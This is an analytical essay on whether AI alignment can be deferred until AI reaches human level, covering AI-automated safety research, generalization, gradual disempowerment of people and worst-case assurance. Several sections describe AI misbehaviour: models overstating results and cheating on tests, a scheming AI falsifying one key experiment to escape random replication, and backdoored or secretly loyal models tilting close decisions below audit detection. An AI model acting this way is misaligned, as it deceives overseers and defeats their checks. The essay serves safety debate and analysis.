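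The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores are too low for this to explain much of the result.

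The agents also had to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never accepted a paper, and they noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. The models were better at recognizing poor research than at doing good research, which is mildly encouraging for people who hope to use AI to check AI.

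A test by Epoch AI also required originality, although it had a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best of these attempts, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

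The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, but Owen and Bye could compare each claim with a measured gain. If an AI overstated the strength of a safety argument in the same way, people might have nothing to compare it with. The AI could mislead them even if it had no sinister aims.

One reader of Leike's essay raised a related problem. Human scientists catch errors largely because independent groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If copies of one model do all the research, they may share the same errors of judgement. These errors would also be hard to isolate, because researchers use judgement all the time, even in deciding which results to plot.

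These results may not hold for long. Kinniment and colleagues found that models can complete longer and longer software tasks, and better models than those Kirgis and colleagues tested were already available by December. AI is also improving at less tidy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organization's own tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by one of the researchers' colleagues.

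The order in which AI acquires skills matters as much as the speed. Carlsmith worries that AI might be able to automate capabilities research long before it can do the safety work. The evidence from 2026 fits this worry, because models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Their weakness on other tasks would slow capabilities research too, since it requires inventing new training methods. It would be worse for safety if developers could make a lot of progress through measurable improvements alone.

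### Sabotage by the AI researchers

An AI that wanted power would have a reason to do excellent work on capabilities and poor work on safety. It might falsify a result or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith points out that this raises the standard of evidence, because people then have to guard against deliberate errors as well as accidental ones.

Suppose a safety case depends on 200 experiments. If 5% of them contain honest mistakes, people who repeat ten at random have a 40% chance of finding at least one and learning that the work is unreliable. If the AI has falsified only the one that matters most, they have a 5% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to repeat 190.

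Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this. AI at this level might not be scheming. Developers might catch or prevent scheming. Or they might get good research from a scheming AI by checking everything it produces, an option he calls "quite scary".

A developer that relies on either of the first two needs strong evidence about the motives of a human-level AI, and ordinary good behaviour isn't enough. This is a serious problem for the late threshold, because people would need something close to worst-case assurance about the AIs doing the research before they could trust the worst-case assurance those AIs produced.

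A proponent can reply that the first task is much narrower. Developers would have to show that one AI, working in a sealed data centre on research that experts can mostly follow, wasn't corrupting that research. That is easier than showing that a superintelligence would be safe in every situation it could meet. Bowman's bumpers are meant for AI at about this level. But then a rule that requires no more than typical-case assurance below superintelligence would leave out the one use of human-level AI on which the rest of the plan depends.

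The situation is worse if AI that is able to help can already take over, because the relative-power premise is then false and people need to trust the AI before they use it at all. Carlsmith doubts that the dangerous abilities will come first. He expects an AI capable of taking over to also be able to do alignment research as well as the best humans, partly because it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. So for at least some time before a takeover, somebody would probably have an AI that could do the research. This is a reasonable argument about the order of events, but it doesn't establish whether that period would last a week or a year.

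### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails even if people have plenty of time. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which says in *The Problem* that its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

They accept that researchers can learn many things from weak AI. But in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on their book's website, they write that an AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first AI strong enough to take over. People have to foresee every difference that matters, because overlooking one would leave no chance to repair the AI and try again. This would be very hard even in a mature field. They call the hope of doing it "wildly unrealistic" in a field still in its "alchemy phase", whose practitioners grow their AIs rather than design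 them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that someone who knew what they were doing could, in principle, build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they deny that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today is most of the way to being safe, since it could behave well for many reasons that will stop applying when it has more power.

In the book, they reject leaving alignment work to AI. They write that a human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, and an honest one would admit it. An AI that could solve it would have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses, and they argue that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving the alignment problem. According to Carlsmith, as of early 2024 the institute's leaders wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

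*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay written in reply, offers a way to avoid the single critical try. People would align an AI about as capable as they are, that AI would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so nobody would have to align an AI far more capable than themselves. Each step would resemble the one before it because the supervising AI improves along with the AI it supervises.

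The essay begins with an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, meaning that it would leave democratic institutions in charge even if it could rule the world. Most humans would fail this test. A seemingly kind friend from college told the author that, given the chance, he would kill everybody and replace them with computing matter that felt pleasure. If developers had such an AI, they could run 10,000 copies of it at ten times human speed. In three months, these copies would do 25,000 years' worth of research.

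A more modest version requires only an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. Developers ask it to build an AI they can trust with two-year tasks, then ask that one to build the next, and so on. To supervise the two-year AI, many copies of the one-year AI could work together to grade a single answer, for example, or the one-year AI could set forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers. The essay describes this process as a "basin", in which partly aligned AI builds better-aligned AI.

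A basin exists only if each generation corrects more faults than it adds. Suppose the first AI has 100 faults, and each generation removes half of the faults it inherits and adds ten new ones. The next four generations have 60, 40, 30 and 25 faults, and the number settles near 20. If each generation instead adds ten faults and removes none, there are 200 after ten generations. Even in the first case, people might be able to live with most of the remaining faults, but one of them could be a willingness to seize power.

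Readers objected that the essay assumes what it needs to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can catch that by checking whether the model changed the tests, but it is much less clear how they would check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it easier or harder to oversee. The author replied that people need to align only the first AI in the chain, and that this AI's work doesn't have to go far beyond what they can evaluate. He thought an AI trained to follow instructions on one-year tasks would plausibly follow them on other one-year tasks.

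Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less reassured by limits on task length. 80,000 Hours asked him about the argument that a model trained on week-long or month-long tasks wouldn't learn to take over the world, because no takeover fits into that time. He called it "completely wrong", because a long plan can consist of many short tasks, each of which the model has learned to do. The same reply applies to Leike's idea of giving AI only small, separate pieces of research and combining the results.

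The forum essay aims to rebut near-certainty about an AI takeover, and it does that better than it supports confidence that one will be avoided. Its author considers a takeover plausible and thinks the arguments are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%. In a November lecture reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Paul Christiano, whose work the essay draws on, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

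Barak raises a different objection in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He describes a plan in which people build an expert AI researcher, use it to solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He doesn't expect any time to pass between the first step and the last, because AI's abilities are uneven and many companies in many countries are deploying it as it improves. By the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, he expects society to already depend on AI in places where it could do great harm.

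He also doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea. Like computer security, it needs many layers of protection, some of which people have to build in advance. For example, an AI that finds software flaws is of little use if nobody has a secure way to distribute the fixes. So he would always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety, rather than use AI for safety first and for everything else afterwards. He still expects AI to make safety researchers much more productive. His objection therefore applies far more to the strong form of the late threshold, which leaves the research until AI can do it, than to the weak form.

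### How well good behaviour carries over

All these plans depend on generalization, which is how far behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. If it carries over well, an AI that does research and is honest about small experiments will probably be honest about important ones too, and perhaps stay honest even when it could seize power.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives some grounds for hope that AI training carries over to new situations. Models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to humans, who evolved to reproduce but invented contraception. The paper replies that most people still want children, and usually their own, so evolution's training carried over better than the comparison suggests.

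Irving recalls a worse result at DeepMind, where he worked around 2022 on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite, but it would write horrible racist poems.

Anthropic has tested generalization on older Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that a model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas behaved much better when it faced dilemmas of its own. On one test with fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it improved on that test but not on separate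 audits.

The last result is a reason for caution about the scores in Leike's essay, because a developer can reduce one kind of misbehaviour to zero and still learn little about other kinds. The success with advice is more encouraging, because giving good advice and resisting temptation are quite different tasks.

Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In these cases, training failed to carry over from one ordinary situation to another. A real chance at power would differ much more from ordinary situations, and researchers can't rehearse it. If alignment training is unreliable even across ordinary situations, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how an AI would behave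 when given that chance.

### Evidence that may come too late

Irving expects something like a phase change at about human level. People can usually judge the work of models below that level and correct their mistakes, but models above it increasingly decide what feedback their successors learn from. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' plans to combine training in good character, supervision of AI by AI, and close monitoring could work. But the evidence for these plans comes from models below that level.

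In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) argues for pausing AI development now. Several of the most basic debates about AI safety are still open, and he thinks people can't expect to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't mean this as a precise estimate.

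A proponent of a late threshold would rather use the period before superintelligence to find the answers, and people can learn much of what they need to know about human-level AI by studying it. But Irving argues that if the methods might fail only once AI is better than its supervisors, people can't tell from a long run of earlier successes whether to go on.

Theory might supply some of the missing evidence, because a theorem can apply to systems that nobody has built. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research nonprofit that intends to combine mathematicians with a great deal of AI. He thinks theoretical work is unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Theory is also the kind of evidence Leike hoped for in 2023, and it suits the strengths of current AI much better than open-ended research does. Even a proof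 that some method can't work would be useful, since developers could then abandon that method. But a proof of safety is only as reliable as its assumptions about the real AI, and people would have to judge those themselves.

Irving and Carlsmith both want people to be able to slow down, but their reasoning favours different times. If only one pause is possible, Carlsmith's argument for the sweet spot favours waiting until AI can do a lot of the research, which requires people to recognize the sweet spot while they are in it. Irving would pause before people have to make that judgement. He doesn't think this would cost the economy much, because companies have barely begun to learn what they can do with existing models.

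## The objection from gradual disempowerment

Suppose human-level AI never tries to take over and honestly helps people make superintelligence safe. People could still lose control of their institutions if those institutions no longer depended on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

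The process is gradual only in comparison with a sudden takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, compares the term to "slow takeoff". People can depend on AI without being disempowered by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Disempowered people might still be numerous and well off.

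### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and fairly cooperative even when nobody demands it. This second pressure is easy to overlook because every society has had it; even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their police and armies.

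If AI can do the work that institutions now need people to do, people lose much of their deliberate control over those institutions. For example, a strike has little effect on an employer that has replaced its workers with AI.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. A company may undercut its competitors by replacing staff with AI, and outpace them by letting AI make decisions that managers don't check. Using AI also avoids the minimum wage and social security contributions that employers owe human workers. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI even more attractive to employers.

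### The economy and culture

Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so most economic activity is people making things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that give companies a reason to care what they want.

People might get richer and still lose influence. If consumer spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, consumers could buy twice as much, but their share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%, and most production would serve other purposes, such as building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

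Kulveit and colleagues treat cultural ideas as competing to spread, much as genes do. Until now, ideas have depended on people to survive, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful one going without human followers. They could also produce persuasive new ideologies faster than people learn to resist them.

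A small example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because AI models reproduce it so easily, though it did little damage.

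### A state that needs its workers less

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and willingly follow the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and fear of this restrains rulers. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that restraint. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may be unable to understand or challenge it without using more AI.

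The effect on taxes is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 50 of them from taxes on work. AI then reduces human labour income by 80%, so at the same tax rates these taxes bring in only 10 units. If other revenue makes up the missing 40, the state still raises 100 units but depends on workers for only 10% of its revenue, down from 50%.

This reduces what the state gains by looking after workers. A general strike that stopped all work for a month used to cost it about 4.2% of a year's revenue in lost taxes on work, and now costs it 0.8%. If a training programme used to bring in $3 of later taxes for every $1 it cost, it now brings in 60 cents and no longer pays for itself, though the government may still fund it because voters want it.

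Other revenue might not make up the whole loss. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation as shifting income towards capital, which governments tax more lightly, so tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy. But even if other revenue rose only from 50 units to 70, workers would still supply just 12.5% of the total, so the state would be poorer but not much more dependent on them.

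### The "intelligence curse"

*Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries often have worse government and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, partly because their rulers can get rich without educating their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies even less reason to invest in people. Oil runs out, and people still have to extract it and administer the country, whereas AI keeps improving and could do the administration too.

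Drago and Laine suggest looking at where states get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other countries start to rely on AI companies the way these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse is taking hold.

The record of oil states is mixed, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and neither had changed autocrats since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, according to research cited by Drago and Laine, who think AI surveillance would remove that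 threat.

Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country remains one of the world's best-run democracies. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and one study finds that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. This is good evidence that incentives alone don't determine how a state treats its people. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries and army. No state has yet been in a position where it hardly needs its people, so we don't know whether democracy would survive that.

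### How losses spread

A healthy institution might make up for a failing one. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI and give them the money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends passing such a tax early, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of rescue can backfire. People who used to pay for the state now depend on it for their income, which shifts power from them to the state. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture also gains power over what they read. Wealth can also corrupt a healthy institution, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the money and the motive to do the same.

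Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens may lose ground to countries that don't.

### What this does to the late threshold

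The late threshold compares AI's strength with that of institutions, and assumes that institutions stay strong and on people's side. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions, and their argument needs neither superintelligence nor hostile AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches similar conclusions about AI at human level. He expects that elites who no longer need other people's labour would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He also worries that people will learn fewer skills and find fewer successful people to learn from, so that human productivity collapses. (He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and thinks AI might instead create great abundance and freedom.)

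The relative-power premise could remain true throughout. AI would never have to overpower an institution, because the people in charge would hand over the work themselves.

Gradual disempowerment would also make the late threshold harder to enforce. In the tax example, suppose the 40 units of new revenue come from AI companies. As superintelligence approaches, the government has to stop those companies from building it until they can provide worst-case assurance. They could keep selling their existing models in the meantime, so the government wouldn't lose all 40 units, but the companies would have far more influence over it than they have now. Officials might even rely on the companies' models to judge whether the threshold was near. Passing the law early would help, but the government would still have to enforce it.

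This objection matters more the longer the window before superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, institutions would have little time to decay. If the window lasted 20 years, safety researchers would have plenty of time, but companies and governments would also have time to stop needing people. So if proponents of a late threshold answer the objection from fast takeoff by predicting slow progress, they strengthen this one.

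### Owners, voters and their advisers

The fullest critique is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum. It finds the argument convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up with the power. It accepts that everyone might lose power even if researchers have solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

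The critique's main economic point is that if AI does all the work and earns nothing, the income that was paid as wages goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs did earn at more than 50%. To protect everyone else, a state could give each citizen capital and let them spend only the returns, so they wouldn't need a new payment from the state each year.

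Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to own the right assets during an upheaval. England's landowners, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and formal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, though he has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power peacefully with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of influence.

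The critique makes a similar argument about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they can ask truthful AI advisers what is likely to happen, and they have every reason to cooperate if the advisers predict that they will all lose control. Kulveit doubts that these people are really in charge, since the head of a large institution often serves the institution more than it serves them. He also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, and if it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. The critic replies that officials would foresee either outcome and change the AI's goals.

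That answer is persuasive about presidents and chief executives, who could insist on a change, but less so about ordinary citizens, who lose most of their leverage apart from their votes. For them, it makes little difference whether power passes to a machine or to a few dozen people.

The critic also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run a ministry better and carry out voters' wishes more faithfully than its current staff do. This is a fair point against measuring human influence by how many decisions people make themselves. Handing over a decision is safer if people can still notice a bad result and take the decision back.

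### Competition and resistance

Competition doesn't obviously require people to give up ownership. As the critic points out, an owner can compete by letting AI run a business unsupervised and collecting the profits. Governments can also regulate companies, and agreements between the leading AI companies or countries may be feasible because there are few of them.

The critic nevertheless tries to make the best case for the opposite view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who like flattery. Companies stop offering models that speak frankly about the long-term danger, because such models make the companies look bad. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing and hear warnings as attacks. In the end, people have to use AIs that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the resources to worthless aims.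 The critic finds this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual disempowerment scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but in his view they leave out feedback that would slow it down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Workers who expect AI to replace them may therefore organize long before it can.

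History offers some support for this. As Carvalho recounts, the industrial revolution led to upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, which governments built welfare states to head off. But those governments needed their workers and soldiers, which gave them leverage. If opposition depends on the same leverage, it will work best early, before people lose that leverage. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture, which he calls a social singularity.

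### Evidence from AI use and from models

The most direct data come from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to check them for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked Claude to write all their romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged, and a few later regretted it.

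These rates are low, but among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so training models to please people might make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* adds that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The figures fit that conclusion, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it.

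The study is only indirect evidence for the thesis, because it measures what might happen to individuals in single conversations, not whether governments and companies still need people. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they describe that scenario as more permanent and pervasive than anything they measured. They suggest one connection: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will stop reflecting human values before AI replaces anyone.

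Better evidence would be a lasting fall in labour's share of income, or a rise in the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking both. They report that labour's share has been stable, which shows that earlier technologies did not start this process. AI still might, because those technologies replaced narrower skills.

Economic models suggest that the outcome depends on conditions nobody yet knows. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share recovers from about 40% to about 60% if automation creates enough new tasks for people. But if AI suppliers gain more power over prices, foreign owners move towards owning all the country's capital. A country's citizens could then lose control even though every owner is human, which matters for the critic's argument about human owners.

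The change may also come suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses how firms respond to steady improvements in AI. In one case, firms gradually reduce the human share of their workforce. In another, every firm is either all human or all machine, and the human firms disappear once machine production becomes cheaper. In the second case, a government that waited for a clear decline in employment would get no warning.

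Other models concern lost skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) links people's ability to how much they delegate, and estimates the rate of loss as

β = −ln(1 − d) / t,

where d is the share of ability that people lose over t years. If people lost 20% of a skill in two years, β would be about 0.11 a year, and at that rate they would have half the skill left after about six years. Beyond a critical threshold in the model, the loss becomes self-reinforcing and irreversible. Randomized trials could measure how fast people really lose skills, and the paper recommends running them. A lost skill isn't always a lost power, however. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS are no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. Losing the ability to judge a government's plans would be a different matter.

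*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that respond to visible crises and neglect slower dangers. In the simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI's decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it, because people are losing the expertise they need to use them. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of long-term institutions and requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves. The dates depend on the model's assumptions, so the simulation illustrates how safeguards could fail but is poor evidence of when they would.

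### Whether worst-case assurance would help

The strongest reply to this objection accepts most of the gradual disempowerment thesis. A bookkeeping AI could have perfect worst-case assurance and still replace a bookkeeper. If millions of such replacements leave people powerless, no single model is at fault, so testing models individually would not find the cause. The objection may therefore show that requiring worst-case assurance only for superintelligent AI is insufficient, without showing that anyone needs it earlier.

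The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann makes a parallel argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November 2026. He writes that alignment "does not compose": a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a whole, and an aligned group need not be good for society. He cites research on software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The police record more crime there, so the software sends more of them, and this cycle can run out of control even if every record is accurate. In another study, organizations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although their models had learned to follow Claude's constitution.

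Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on groups of agents established that each agent started out perfectly aligned. The studies support his claim that safety training for single models isn't enough, but they can't show what would happen with models that had worst-case assurance. He recommends continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society instead of one-time certification.

Requiring assurance early could still slow disempowerment, because companies couldn't use advanced AI to replace people until some developer met the requirement. After that, people might hand over decisions faster than before, since they would have better reasons to trust the AI.

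Assurance that covers only obedience could do harm. Human soldiers restrain a ruler because they may disobey, and an army of AIs that reliably did what the ruler wanted would remove that restraint. To protect citizens, the assurance would have to show that the AIs would refuse orders that help someone seize permanent power, and people would have to agree in advance which orders those are.

Stronger assurance would help most against AI with hidden loyalties. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes crude sabotage, which is fairly easy to detect because the AI performs worse, from attacks that give the AI a concealed purpose. For example, an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase, so it behaves normally during testing. A more sophisticated attack would give the model a secret loyalty to a company, a politician or a foreign state.

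Suppose a government uses such a model to advise on 10,000 close decisions a year, and the model tips 2% of them, or 200 a year, in its developer's favour. Each of the 200 looks defensible because the decision was close. If auditors review 100 decisions at random, they will see about two tilted ones and probably find nothing wrong with either. The model's average record is excellent, so typical-case assurance could easily miss the problem, and after some years the developer might be too powerful to challenge. Evidence about the model's training and its behaviour when it could benefit its developer could prevent this.

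Hidden loyalties also undermine the critic's reassurance, which relies on leaders having truthful advisers. A milder problem would be a model that has no secret purpose but tells officials what they like to hear, which the approval ratings in the chat study suggest people might prefer. Good testing in ordinary use could find this flattery, so the problem calls for better typical-case assurance.

A government could therefore demand strong evidence against hidden loyalties for any AI that advises its leaders, helps enforce its laws or controls its weapons, however capable the AI is. Such a rule would apply well before superintelligence, but to far fewer systems than a general requirement. It would not help people whose work an honest AI had taken over. They would need measures like the ones Kulveit and colleagues suggest, adopted while governments still had reasons to listen to them.
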